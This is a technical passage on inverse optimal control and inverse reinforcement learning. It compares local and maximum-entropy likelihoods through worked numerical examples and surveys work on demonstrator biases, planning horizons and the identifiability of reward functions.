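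Bečanović, Jovanović and Bonnet (2024), in *Reliability of Single-Level Equality-Constrained Inverse Optimal Control*, go further and advise against inverse KKT in its current form. They cite an earlier experiment with a two-joint arm in which noise of 0.1 degrees caused large errors in both the weights and the trajectory. The usual alternative is a bilevel method, which repeatedly solves the forward problem and compares the result with the recording. Bečanović and colleagues replace this loop with a single optimisation over the weights and the trajectory, which minimises the distance to the recording while requiring the first-order conditions to hold exactly.

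Bečanović and colleagues tested the single-level method on one simulated reaching movement of a two-joint arm, with five cost terms. They added noise to each joint at 11 levels, from 0.1 to 10 degrees, and tested every combination. The single-level method took 0.55 seconds on average, and the bilevel method took 8.24. Large errors in the weights occurred at only a few noise levels, and the error in the trajectory grew in proportion to the noise. Sometimes the weights were wrong but the trajectory was right, which they attribute to features with similar effects, such as joint velocity and joint jerk. They call the results preliminary. The study set no limits on the actions and did not run inverse KKT on the same data.

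Qu and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for linear systems. Their KKT method works well on clean data but poorly on noisy data, for which they developed a bilevel version.

### Telling peaks from valleys

The gradient is zero at valleys and saddle points as well as at peaks. Reversing the sign of every weight turns each peak into a valley and leaves the residual unchanged. A rule such as w₁² + w₂² = 1 allows both signs, so we cannot tell from the residual whether a driver seeks the lane centre or avoids it.

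Requiring positive weights does not fully solve the problem. Suppose the features are two bumps, exp(−(u − 1)²/2) and exp(−(u − 5)²/2), centred on the two side streets, and a driver turns at u = 3, halfway between them. With equal weights, the slopes cancel and the residual is zero, although this is the worst place to turn between the streets. If each weight is one half, the second derivative there is +0.41, so the local likelihood is undefined and the analyst at least gets a warning. Bečanović and colleagues warn that their method can also settle on saddles or on the worst trajectories, though this did not happen in their tests.

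Second derivatives can help choose among rewards that all satisfy the first-order conditions. In *Option Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Lee and Hwang (2019) describe the demonstrator by a policy with adjustable parameters, which gives the probability of each action in each state. They first construct the rewards for which the gradient of the expected total reward with respect to these parameters is zero. Ideally they would then choose a combination of these rewards that makes the Hessian of the expected total reward negative definite, but they report that this is rarely possible in practice.

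They therefore use a shortcut. They keep only the candidate features whose Hessians are negative definite, compute the trace of each Hessian, and choose weights whose squares sum to one to make the combined trace as negative as possible. For two features with traces of −3 and −4, the weights are 0.6 and 0.8. Both weights are positive, so the combined reward still has a peak.

The trace adds the curvatures, whereas the determinant in the local likelihood multiplies them. A reward with second derivatives of −10 and −0.1 has a trace of −10.1, so the trace rule ranks it slightly above one with −5 and −5, whose trace is −10. The determinants of −H are 1 and 25, so the local likelihood would strongly favour the second. The trace rule can therefore select a reward that barely changes with one of the demonstrator's choices.

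## What kind of demonstrator each likelihood describes

In the derivation, the local likelihood is an approximation to the maximum-entropy likelihood that takes less computation. Levine and Koltun also interpret it as describing a demonstrator who optimised locally instead of planning globally. Any difference from the maximum-entropy answer is an error if the local likelihood is only an approximation, but the maximum-entropy answer may itself be wrong if the demonstrator did optimise locally.

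### Splitting the probability by basin

Every peak of total reward has its own basin. Let Zⱼ be the integral of exp(r) over basin j, so that Z is the sum of all the Zⱼ. If the demonstration u lies in basin j, its maximum-entropy probability splits into two factors:

P(u | x₀) = (Zⱼ / Z) · (exp(r(u)) / Zⱼ).

The first factor is the probability that the demonstrator ends up in basin j. The second is the probability of these particular actions, given that basin. If the peak is close to quadratic and the demonstration lies near the top, the Gaussian integral in the Laplace approximation is close to Zⱼ. The local likelihood L therefore approximates the second factor and drops the first:

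log P(u | x₀) ≈ log(Zⱼ / Z) + L.

For the driver who turned at u = 0.5, the density was 0.484 under the local likelihood and 0.058 when the partition function included both streets. Their ratio, 0.12, is the probability that the maximum-entropy model assigns to the first street.

The dropped factor depends on both the height of each peak and the volume V around it, because Zⱼ is approximately exp(height) × V. The maximum-entropy model therefore gives a route with many variations that are almost as good a higher probability than an equally good route with few. A person who compared only the best version of each route would not favor the first one, so the model also makes a specific assumption about how people choose between basins.

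### Ten demonstrations at two peaks

An invented reward with one action and two peaks shows what the dropped factor contains:

exp(r(u)) = exp(a − k(u + 1)²/2) + exp(b − k(u − 1)²/2), with k = 25.

The left peak is at −1 with height a, and the right peak is at 1 with height b. Demonstrations scatter around each peak with a standard deviation of 0.2, so the two groups barely overlap. The analyst knows k and wants to find b − a, which is how much better the right peak is.

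Suppose three demonstrations are at the left peak and seven at the right. Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of the right basin is 1/(1 + exp(a − b)). The likelihood is highest when this probability equals the observed 70 percent, which gives b − a = ln(7/3), or about 0.85.

| b − a | Probability of the right basin | Global log likelihood | Local log likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.03 | 6.90 |
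| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 6.90 |
| 2 | 0.88 | −0.36 | 6.90 |
| 4 | 0.98 | −5.28 | 6.90 |

The local likelihood is the same in every row because raising the right peak changes the slope and curvature at either peak only negligibly. Even the global estimate is imprecise with ten demonstrations. Its standard error is 0.69, so we can't rule out 0 or 2.

The estimate also depends on the width of each peak. If the right peak had four times the curvature, it would be half as wide, and the same seven demonstrations would imply a height difference of 1.54.

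### A demonstrator who climbs the nearest hill

Suppose that b − a is really 2, but the demonstrator starts from a random action and improves it until no small change helps, without ever comparing the peaks. Levine and Koltun produced the locally optimal examples for their navigation experiment in a similar way, by optimising from random starting points.

The boundary between the basins is at about −0.04, so if the starting points are spread evenly between −2 and 2, 51 percent of the climbs end at the right peak. If the demonstrations divide exactly in half, the global estimate of b − a is zero. After 100 demonstrations its standard error is 0.2, so the true value of 2 is ten standard errors away. If the demonstrator's habits put 70 percent of the starting points on the left, the global estimate is −0.85, which has the wrong sign.

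The fitted global model still predicts this demonstrator's behaviour well. With b − a at zero, it places half of the demonstrations at each peak, as observed. *Moment Matching, GANs, and all that* treats the idea that demonstrations come from a probability distribution as a convenient fiction. This fiction does little harm if the analyst wants to reproduce the behaviour, but here it gives the wrong estimate of the demonstrator's preference.

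The local likelihood doesn't recover the 2 either, because it leaves b − a undetermined. This is appropriate, since this demonstrator's choice of peak contains almost no information about b − a. When the same features determine both the height and the curvature of a peak, the scatter around the peaks can still provide some information about b − a.

### The demonstrator for whom the local likelihood is exact

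The local likelihood does not integrate to one over all possible demonstrations, as a probability density must. When the two peaks are equally high, it forms a bell with an area of one around −1 and another around 1, so the total is about two. The formula is undefined close to the midpoint, where the reward curves upward, but the density on either side of that region is negligible.

The density integrates to about one per peak only if the reward is nearly quadratic around each peak, over the range where demonstrations usually fall. For the reward exp(−u²/2), which flattens out close to its peak, the density integrates to only about 0.5.

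Multiplying each bell by a fixed probability of reaching its peak, such as one half each or 0.7 and 0.3, makes the total probability one again. If these probabilities do not depend on the reward weights, they add only a constant to the log likelihood, and the best weights stay the same. For quadratic peaks, maximising the local likelihood is therefore correct for a demonstrator who reaches a basin for reasons unrelated to the weights, like the driver who knew only one route.

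The random climber fits this description almost perfectly. The weights do affect where the boundary between the basins lies, which is why 51 percent of the climbs ended at the right peak instead of 50. An analyst who knew the distribution of starting points could in principle use this difference to learn about the weights, but would need about 2,300 demonstrations before it exceeded one standard error.

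The argument fails if the number of peaks changes with the weights. A reward with ten peaks has a total density of about ten, so fitting can increase the likelihood by placing a separate peak at every demonstration, as with the narrow bumps described earlier.

The demonstrator's actions also have to vary around the peak, because the local likelihood has no maximum when every demonstration is exactly at the top. A demonstrator who follows the Langevin procedure, moving uphill with added noise, varies in the right way, because the noise soon spreads the actions around the nearest peak in proportion to exp(r). In the two-peak example, crossing the valley takes far longer because it is more than ten units below either peak. The local likelihood applies if the demonstrator stops before crossing, and the global likelihood applies if the demonstrator continues until crossings in both directions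 have balanced out.

The local likelihood approximates the global one well when a single basin holds nearly all the probability under every set of weights worth considering. Otherwise the two likelihoods describe different demonstrators, and the analyst has to decide which is closer to the person who gave the demonstration.

Many people will be somewhere in between. A commuter may compare two familiar routes and never think of a third. Sun and colleagues' model of merging drivers separates the choice of manoeuvre from its execution. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (2025), which covers robots learning from a few demonstrations, similarly models limited rationality both in the choice of tasks and in the movements that carry them out.

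### Whether local optimality is a weaker assumption

Levine and Koltun call their assumption "strictly less restrictive" than global optimality. This is correct as a condition on the demonstration when the reward is smooth and its best trajectory does not reach any limits on the actions.

The formula requires slightly more than local optimality, because the reward must also curve downward in every direction. The reward −u⁴ has its global maximum at zero, but its second derivative there is also zero. A demonstration at that point has an exact maximum-entropy density of 0.55, whereas the local formula gives it a density of zero. The formula also gives the wrong density for a globally optimal driver who holds the accelerator to the floor.

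As a probability model, the local likelihood also assumes that the demonstrator's actions around each peak have covariance −H⁻¹, so they vary less where mistakes reduce the reward more. The global model makes the same assumption near a peak, so switching to the local likelihood relaxes only the assumption about how the demonstrator chooses between basins.

Suppose a driver cares ten times as much about lane position as about speed, with

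r = −10u₁² − u₂²,

where u₁ and u₂ are the errors in steering and speed. Under either likelihood, the variance of the speed error should be ten times that of the steering error. But suppose the driver always aims for zero error and has an equally unsteady hand and foot, so that both errors have a variance of 0.04. With enough demonstrations, the fit gives both weights a value of 12.5, and the tenfold preference disappears. The two likelihoods are identical here because the reward is quadratic, so a global calculation would not help.

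### Scatter from the senses and the muscles

*Inverse Optimal Control Adapted to the Noise Characteristics* (Schultheis, Straub and Rothkopf, 2021) models the causes of such errors. In human movement, random error grows in proportion to the strength of the control signal, and sensory uncertainty grows with the size of the stimulus. The demonstrator in this model knows this and chooses movements that minimise the expected cost.

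This changes what the best movement is. Suppose someone reaches for a target 1 metre away, and the standard deviation of the error is half the intended distance u. If the only cost is the squared distance from the target, the expected reward is

−w[(u − 1)² + 0.25u²].

The second term comes from the noise, but it has the same form as a penalty on effort. The best intention is to reach 0.8 metres, since a longer reach is less accurate. An analyst who fits a target weight and an effort weight with the local likelihood gets 2.5 and 0.625, although the demonstrator's reward includes no effort penalty. These estimates do not depend on the true w, because multiplying the reward by a constant does not change the best intention or the noise.

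To avoid such errors, Schultheis and colleagues distinguish between what the demonstrator knows and what the experimenter knows. The demonstrator estimates the state from noisy observations and acts on that estimate. The experimenter sees the movements but neither the observations nor the estimate. For each candidate cost function, their method first finds the demonstrator's best way of estimating and acting. It then steps through the recording, predicting each next state, comparing the prediction with the data, and updating a Gaussian distribution over the demonstrator's estimate.

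They recovered cost functions from simulated movements and applied the method to experimental data. In these examples, they treated the dynamics and noise levels as known and inferred only the costs. Their reason is that researchers often have good models of a subject's noise, while the costs are usually the least understood. Because the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic, which distant basin the demonstrator chose is hardly an issue.

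*Probabilistic inverse optimal control for non-linear partially observable systems* (Straub, Koeppl, Rothkopf and colleagues, 2023) combines the two explanations of scatter. Its method linearises a model in which the demonstrator has noisy senses and movements and can also choose actions at random, as the maximum-entropy model prescribes, with a covariance set by the curvature. The analyst can therefore estimate noise levels along with costs, instead of attributing all the variation to weak preferences.

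Straub and colleagues tested the method on simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, on human navigation and reaching, and on a problem in which the demonstrator sees better in a lit area. In that problem, a detour through the light may be worthwhile for the information it provides. A model that assumes perfect vision would have to explain the detour by a preference for the lit area or a low cost of travel. They report that their method can separate perceptual uncertainty from these costs. But because it extrapolates locally from one trajectory, it addresses the source of the scatter, not how the demonstrator chose a basin.

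### Planners who look only a few steps ahead

A demonstrator with a short planning horizon may fail even the local test. Suppose the person pushing the cart towards position 3 has two pushes but plans only one step ahead. The reward for position counts only at the end, so the first push seems to take effort for no reward, and the person doesn't push. At the second step, the best push is then 1.5.

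The gradient of total reward at (0, 1.5) is (3, 0). A small first push would have increased total reward, so the demonstration is not locally optimal. If the analyst fits a weight on reaching the target and another on effort, the local likelihood gives 0.55 and 0.86, so the demonstrator appears to care less about the target than they do. The true weights are both 1. An analyst who knew about the one-step horizon could use the second push alone, which implies equal weights.

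A short planning horizon can also determine which basin the demonstrator ends up in. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra et al., 2019) describes a simulated agent that can see only nearby rewards. It goes straight to the closest one and never discovers a better one further away. Under a global likelihood, this looks like a deliberate preference for the closer reward.

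*Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) plans a fixed number of steps K ahead from each state. It finds the best controls for those steps under the current cost function, compares the predicted states with the demonstrations and adjusts the cost. The controls include Gaussian noise whose covariance Σ does not come from the curvature of the reward. The method needs a simulator that can restart from any recorded state, but not a formula for the dynamics.

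A fixed horizon is still a simplification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong et al., 2026) cites experiments in which people planned less far ahead under time pressure and stopped exploring a sequence of moves after a large loss. Someone who stops at large losses will rarely find a better optimum if the path to it includes one.

Their method learns one reward function and several policies, each of which explicitly sums rewards over a different number of steps. A separate network estimates how much weight to give each policy in each state. They tested the method on 52 people in a simulated pedestrian-crossing task and 47 in a highway-overtaking task. The horizons ranged from 2 to 10 steps for pedestrians and from 2.4 to 4.8 seconds for drivers.

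| Task | Standard method | State-dependent horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 54.9% | 64.7% |
| Highway overtaking | 62.9% | 71.8% |

The figures are the percentages of actions each method predicted correctly in held-out episodes. The standard method is adversarial IRL, which trains a reward function and a policy against each other and assumes the demonstrator plans over the full horizon.

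The improvement does not prove that people used the inferred horizons, because a mixture of policies is more flexible than a single policy. Each policy also has a learned estimate of the value beyond its horizon, so even the 2-step policy partly accounts for the distant future. The inferred depths do correlate with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which suggests that they reflect something about the person. The learned reward was also consistent with the standard method's, so most of the gain probably came from a better model of planning.

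Shorter horizons can work well at larger scales too. Kim and colleagues cite a route-prediction study by Barnes and co-workers (2024) in which a ten-step horizon predicted routes at least as well as an unlimited one.

### Demonstrators who are mistaken about the world

A demonstrator can also plan perfectly with false beliefs. Suppose someone gives the cart a single push u to bring it to position 3, again at a cost of u². The cart moves by u, but the demonstrator thinks it will move by 2u, and so chooses a push of 1.2 instead of 1.5, the best push under correct beliefs. An analyst who assumes the demonstrator's beliefs are correct concludes that the weight on reaching the target is two thirds of the weight on effort, when the two are equal.

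Both explanations imply that the push is always 40 percent of the distance, so the analyst cannot tell them apart by observing single pushes, however many there are and wherever the target is. The analyst needs another kind of evidence, such as what the demonstrator does after seeing the cart stop short.

*Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics* (Daptardar, Schrater and Pitkow, 2019) infers beliefs and rewards together. It assumes an animal acts optimally according to its own model of the task. Before looking at any behaviour, it trains a policy that takes the model's parameters as an input, so that the policy covers a range of possible beliefs and rewards. It then searches for the parameters that make the observed actions most probable.

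Daptardar and colleagues test their method on a virtual-reality game in which an agent steers towards a briefly visible firefly. In the one-dimensional version, one unknown is how far the agent thinks each action will move it. An error in this belief is the same kind of mistake as the one about the cart. The method recovered the parameters of simulated agents as accurately as the data allowed. Daptardar and colleagues acknowledge that inferring rewards and assumed dynamics together is ill-posed in general and solvable only with a sufficiently constrained model.

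Inattention has similar effects. A commuter who ignores tolls out of habit may still care about money. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) deals with this by collecting extra demonstrations after telling the person which features to attend to. It assumes the reward is the same in both sets, but how closely the person's actions follow each feature can differ between them. The instruction provides information about attention that the original demonstrations lack.

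Mistaken beliefs can make demonstrations more informative. *Human irrationality* (2021) gives an example with two rewards near a dangerous hole. A rational person avoids the area whichever reward is larger, so their behaviour does not show which one they prefer. An over-optimistic person heads for the larger reward, but the analyst can infer the preference from this only if they know the person is optimistic.

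### Inferring the planner and the reward together

Since each of these demonstrators needs a different likelihood, it is tempting to let the data choose. The two-peak example shows why this is hard. Suppose the probability of choosing the right peak is

1 / (1 + exp(−α(b − a))),

where α measures how strongly the demonstrator responds to the difference in height. With α = 1 this is the maximum-entropy model, and with α = 0 the heights have no effect. If 70 percent of the demonstrations are at the right peak, the data determine only the product α(b − a), which is 0.85.

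| How the demonstrator chooses a peak | Implied b − a |
|---|---|
| Follows the maximum-entropy model, α = 1 | 0.85 |
| Responds less strongly, α = 0.42 | 2 |
| Tends to choose the worse peak, α = −1 | −0.85 |
| Goes right 70 percent of the time out of habit | Any value |

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove a general version of this result. They define a planner as any function that maps a reward function to behaviour, and show that for every reward function and every behaviour, some planner maps the first to the second. The proof is short because it only needs a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. The habit in the last row of the table is a planner of this kind.

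They also describe a planner that always takes the action with the highest immediate reward, paired with a reward of 1 for whatever the demonstrator did and 0 for anything else. The temporary feature in Levine and Koltun's search is similar to this reward, but smooth. A third pair reverses the sign of the reward and has a planner that minimises it. More observations cannot rule out any of these pairs, even if the analyst knows exactly what the demonstrator would do in every state.

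Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simpler explanation, as scientists usually do when several fit equally well, does not work here. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward. The programs for the pairs above are little longer than a description of the behaviour, whereas a realistic account of human biases is long and detailed.

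This part of the argument is less secure than the theorem. A realistic account could be complicated and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, because the behaviour is complicated too. A similar construction would produce degenerate laws of physics, such as a law that lists everything that happens, and few people conclude that simplicity is useless in physics. The reversed pair is harder to dismiss, because reversing both a reward and its planner adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity gives little reason to prefer either version.

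Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the analyst has to add assumptions about what counts as a reasonable planner or reward, and that these cannot come from observation alone. Choosing between the local and global likelihoods requires such an assumption. Ordinary knowledge can support the choice, such as knowing that the driver had no map.

Shah and colleagues tested whether a computer could learn the planner under weaker assumptions. They assumed that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, and either that the person is close to optimal or that the analyst already knows the reward in some of the tasks. When some rewards are known, a neural network first learns how the person turns them into behaviour. The analyst then keeps the network fixed and searches for the rewards that explain the person's behaviour in the other tasks.

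For the two-peak demonstrator, this would mean adding a task in which the peaks have a known height difference of 2. In 20 trials, a maximum-entropy demonstrator should choose the higher peak about 18 times, and a random climber about 10 times. If the demonstrator chooses it 12 times, the estimate of α is 0.20, and the 70 percent in the original task then implies a height difference of about 4.2. That estimate of the height difference is very uncertain, because 12 out of 20 is also consistent with α = 0, in which case the original choices contain no information about the heights.

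Shah and colleagues had mixed results with simulated people who had known biases. Learning the planner could give better reward estimates than assuming the wrong bias, but their neural network planned less accurately than an exact algorithm, and this outweighed the benefit of flexibility. They recommend a compromise between learning everything from data and relying on a fixed model of human behaviour. The methods of Daptardar and colleagues and of Kim and colleagues do this by letting the planner vary in a few specified ways. A similar compromise for the local likelihood would be to add a basin probability with an adjustable α, which the analyst could estimate from tasks with known rewards.

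## Which rewards the demonstrations can identify

Even with the right model of the demonstrator and unlimited demonstrations, several rewards can fit the data equally well. This ambiguity is smallest under the global likelihood, larger under the local likelihood, and largest under the condition that the gradient be zero.

### The constant that the global model leaves open

With enough demonstrations from one start, the analyst learns the probability of every trajectory. Under the maximum-entropy model, total reward is then

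r(u) = log P(u | x₀) + log Z(x₀).

The last term is unknown but is the same for every trajectory from x₀, so the data determine total reward up to one constant for each starting state.

The commuter takes the three routes with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, whose logarithms are −0.41, −1.41 and −2.41. The true total rewards are −12, −13 and −14. Each reward is 11.59 lower than the corresponding log probability, so the log probabilities give the correct differences in reward between routes.

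The constant matters when a new option appears. Suppose the commuter may now stay at home, for a total reward of 0. The true rewards imply a trip to work on about one morning in 108,000, while the logarithms imply a trip on half of all mornings. The features can supply the constant if the reward is a penalty on minutes and euros and staying at home takes neither. The route probabilities then determine both penalties, and so the prediction for the new option. But this relies on the analyst's choice of features, because staying at home was not an option when the trips were recorded.

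The rewards at individual steps are less certain than their total. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives a formula for all the step rewards that produce the same behaviour. For deterministic dynamics without discounting, it is

rₜ(x, u) = log πₜ(u | x) + νₜ(x) − νₜ₊₁(x′),

where π gives the probability of each action, x′ is the next state and ν is any function of time and state that is zero at the end. Along a trajectory, every value of ν cancels except the one at the start. Researchers call this kind of change potential shaping. For example, the analyst could pay the commuter 5 units for turning towards the second junction and charge 5 units for leaving it, without changing the total for any route.

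*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) traces this result to the economists Magnac and Thesmar in 2002 and credits Cao and co-workers with restating it for reinforcement learning in 2021. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour extend it to continuous states and actions.

To report a single reward, the analyst needs a rule for choosing among the tied ones. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) shows that the logarithm of the action probabilities is one of the tied rewards, and uses a normalisation to select a unique one. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) selects a least-squares solution and bounds the error in estimating it from a finite amount of data. This bound limits the estimate's distance from the selected reward, which may differ from the demonstrator's reward.

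### Demonstrations under different dynamics

Two tied rewards can predict different behaviour once the dynamics change. Suppose roadworks send drivers who turn towards the second junction onto the motorway instead. Both turns at the first junction now lead to the same road, but the shaped reward still adds 5 units for the diverted turn and never subtracts them later, so a planner using it would strongly prefer that turn. The commuter would use both turns equally often, and watching this for a few mornings would rule out the shaped reward.

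Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) turn this into a procedure in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the demonstrator follows the maximum-entropy model with a known degree of randomness. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics then determine the weights except in directions where a change amounts to potential shaping or affects only states the demonstrator cannot reach. Combining demonstrations from several sets of dynamics determines the weights in every direction that any one set does, and earlier work showed that two sufficiently different sets can be enough.

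Their algorithm first cycles through the available dynamics to get a rough estimate, then selects the dynamics for each new demonstration that should be most informative. They prove that the reward lost by planning with the estimate, in the worst of the available environments, shrinks in proportion to 1/n up to logarithmic factors, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments. In their experiments, the algorithm needed as few as a fifth of the demonstrations the alternatives did for an equally transferable reward. If the analyst assumes the wrong degree of randomness, the guarantee still holds with an additional error.

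### What slope and curvature leave open

The local likelihood depends on the reward only through its gradient g and Hessian H at the demonstrations, so two rewards that agree on both at every demonstration have the same likelihood. When the reward is a weighted sum of features, this happens if changing the weights from one reward's to the other's changes no gradient or Hessian at the demonstrations. Demonstrations that densely fill a basin can determine total reward there at most up to an additive constant, so the relative heights of peaks in different basins remain undetermined unless the features link the rewards in those basins.

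The zero-gradient condition ignores the Hessian too. The table lists some changes to a reward and whether each approach can detect them. The first two columns are for demonstrations that scatter around their peaks, and the last is for demonstrations that lie exactly on them.

| Change to the reward | Global likelihood | Local likelihood | Zero gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a constant to every trajectory's total | No | No | No |
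| Raise a peak far from all demonstrations | Yes | No | No |
| Sharpen a demonstrated peak without moving it | Yes | Yes | No |
| Double every weight | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse the sign of every weight | Yes | Yes | No |

Reversing the signs changes the local likelihood because −H is then no longer positive definite. A "yes" in the table means only that the likelihood changes, so the true reward may not have the highest likelihood.

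### When a zero gradient determines the weights

For each action, Gθ = 0 gives one linear equation in the K unknown feature weights. If the demonstration is exactly optimal, the true weights satisfy all of these equations, and so does every multiple of those weights. The rank of G, which is the number of independent equations, is therefore at most K − 1.

The solutions form a space of dimension K minus the rank of G, so the weights are unique up to scale exactly when G has rank K − 1. At a lower rank, at least two sets of weights that are not multiples of each other make the demonstration look optimal.

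More demonstrations add rows to G. A new demonstration raises the rank only if it contradicts some combination of weights that all the earlier ones allowed. An invented example uses a cart that starts at position s and receives one push u:

r = −θ₁(s + u − 3)² − θ₂u² − θ₃(s + u)².

The demonstrator wants to reach position 3, dislikes effort and wants to stay near home at position 0. All three weights are really 1. Setting the gradient to zero and dividing by −2 gives

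θ₁(s + u − 3) + θ₂u + θ₃(s + u) = 0.

From s = 0, the best push is 1, and the equation becomes −2θ₁ + θ₂ + θ₃ = 0. The weights (1, 1, 1) satisfy it, but so do (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2). Repeating the demonstration from the same start gives the same equation. From s = 3, the best push is −1, which gives −θ₁ − θ₂ + 2θ₃ = 0. Together the two equations have rank 2, so only multiples of (1, 1, 1) satisfy both.

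If every demonstration started at 0, neither likelihood would do better, because effort and distance from home would be the same function of u. Varied starting points help all three approaches.

With noisy demonstrations, G usually has rank K, so only zero weights satisfy every equation. The eigenvalues of GᵀG then measure how poorly different combinations of weights fit the demonstrations. If the squares of the weights must sum to one, the residual method returns the eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue. If the second-smallest eigenvalue is almost as low, a very different combination of weights fits nearly as well.

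The equations can also accumulate during a single recording. *Online Inverse Optimal Control for Control-Constrained Discrete-Time Systems* (Molloy, Ford and Perez, 2020) adds each time step to a running matrix as it arrives, without storing the trajectory. It skips steps where the action is at a limit, because the gradient need not be zero there, so a driver who keeps the accelerator on the floor contributes no equations. The unknowns are the K weights and the initial costate, which has one entry per state variable, so the matrix must usually reach a higher rank before the answer is unique.

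### Uniqueness in linear-quadratic problems

In the linear-quadratic case, the dynamics are linear and the demonstrator minimises the sum of uᵀu + xᵀQx over the task, where the matrix Q contains the unknown costs. The coefficient on uᵀu is 1, which fixes the scale, so the rank condition requires the equations to have full rank instead of one less than full rank.

Zhang, Umenberger and Hu (2018) prove in *Inverse Quadratic Optimal Control for Discrete-Time Linear Systems* that Q is then unique, provided the demonstrations are noiseless, the dynamics are known, and the controls can steer the system to any state. With n state variables, Q contains n(n + 1)/2 separate numbers. The state of an object moving in a plane has two position coordinates and two velocity components, so Q has ten. A single trajectory of seven states with two controls provides ten equations, which is just enough if they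 are independent. They are not independent if, for example, the object starts at rest at the target and stays there. Even with too few independent equations, the requirement that Q never give a negative cost sometimes leaves only one solution.

Whether demonstrations identify a unique Q depends on the length of the task. *Inverse optimal control for averaged cost per stage linear quadratic regulators* (Zhang and Ringh, 2023) shows that Q is generally not unique when the demonstrator minimises the average cost over an unlimited time. In the paper's example, a push u changes a velocity v, and the velocity changes a position p. The costs p² + u² and p² + u² + α(v² + 2vp) produce the same control for small positive α.

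Potential shaping explains the tie. Apart from random disturbances, the next position is p + v, and

v² + 2vp = (p + v)² − p².

The extra cost is therefore α times the change in squared position from one step to the next. Its average over a long time tends to zero because these changes cancel. In a task with a fixed end, the extra cost adds up to α times the difference between the final and initial squared positions. A demonstrator with this extra cost would take more care over the final position, so the end of a recording can distinguish the two costs.

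### Estimating the scale of the weights

The earlier calculation of the best multiplier c for the weights extends from one demonstration to n demonstrations with d actions each. Let q = −gᵀH⁻¹g, which is twice the unclaimed reward at a demonstration. The part of the log likelihood that depends on c is

−½c Σq + ½nd log c,

which is highest at

c = nd / Σq.

In the earlier example with demonstrations at 1.4 and 1.6, the weights 3.75 and 1.25 have the right ratio and give Σq = 0.2. There are two demonstrations with one action each, so c is 10, and the weights become 37.5 and 12.5, as before.

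The relative standard error of the scale c is about √(2/nd) when nd is large, provided that the reward is quadratic, the demonstrator follows the model, and the analyst already knows the ratio of the weights. A single robot-arm demonstration with 400 torques therefore gives the scale with a standard error of about 7 percent. Dozens of demonstrations with one action each would give a far rougher estimate.

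The formula diverges for perfect demonstrations, so in practice its result depends on whatever keeps Σq above zero. Suppose a numerical solver produces the arm's movement and stops when it is within 10⁻⁸ units of the best total reward. Then Σq is 2 × 10⁻⁸ and c is 2 × 10¹⁰. This value depends on the solver's stopping rule, not on preferences. If a person moves perfectly and the only errors come from the sensor, halving the size of those errors makes the estimated weights four times larger.

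In such cases, the analyst should fix the scale by convention, as the residual method does. The ratios of the weights may still be informative.

### How features carry evidence to distant places

A demonstration in one place can be evidence about the reward in another if the same feature applies in both. A driver who keeps to the centre of one road shows how much lane-keeping matters on every road, because the same weight applies everywhere. Without shared features, the reward learned from a recording would be useful only on the road where the driver made it.

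Features can even bring back some information about the relative height of distant peaks. Suppose total reward consists of two well-separated Gaussian bumps,

r(u) = θ₁ exp(−(u − m₁)²/2s₁²) + θ₂ exp(−(u − m₂)²/2s₂²),

and the demonstrator sometimes acts near m₁ and sometimes near m₂. The weights are the heights of the bumps. The curvature at the top of a bump is −θ/s², so demonstrations should scatter around it with variance s²/θ. The height is therefore about s² divided by the observed variance.

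The analyst sees a variance of 0.025 around the first bump and 0.05 around the second. The table shows the heights these variances imply for two choices of the second bump's squared width.

| Squared width of first bump | Squared width of second bump | First height | Second height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 10 | 10 |

If the analyst assumes the two bumps are equally wide, the demonstrator seems to value the first place 5 units more than the second. If the analyst assumes the second bump is wider, the same demonstrations make the two places seem equally good. The analyst infers each result from the scatter in each place and an assumption about how height relates to curvature, without comparing the places directly.

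These heights are based on the curvature at the top of each bump. Evaluating L at the demonstrations gives slightly lower heights. If every demonstration lies one standard deviation from its peak, the heights are 9.5 and 4.4 when the bumps have equal widths, and both are 9.5 when the second bump is wider.

If the demonstrator chooses between bumps as the global model prescribes, the analyst can check the assumed widths against how often the demonstrator visits each one. With equal widths and heights of 10 and 5, the demonstrator would choose the first bump about 100 times as often as the second, so an even split would be strong evidence against equal widths. If the demonstrator instead reaches a bump by habit, the frequencies are not evidence about the widths, and the analyst has to justify the assumed widths in some other way.

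The same caution applies to Levine and Koltun's Gaussian-process variant, which learns how quickly the reward varies with each feature. This learned rate acts like a bump's width, so an error in it also distorts the inferred reward in regions away from the demonstrations.

### An estimate that converges to the wrong value

Even when the data identify a weight, the estimate that maximizes the local likelihood may not converge to it. An example is the reward r(u) = −θu⁴, with one action and one unknown weight, given unlimited demonstrations from the maximum-entropy model. This reward has only one peak, so local and global optimality coincide, and any error in the estimate comes from the Laplace approximation.

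For a candidate weight φ, the derivatives are g = −4φu³ and H = −12φu². The local log likelihood of a demonstration is therefore

L = −⅔φu⁴ + ½ log φ + terms without φ.

Averaged over the demonstrations, this is highest at φ = 3 / (4E[u⁴]). Under the true model, integration by parts gives E[u⁴] = 1/(4θ). Substituting this gives

φ = 3θ.

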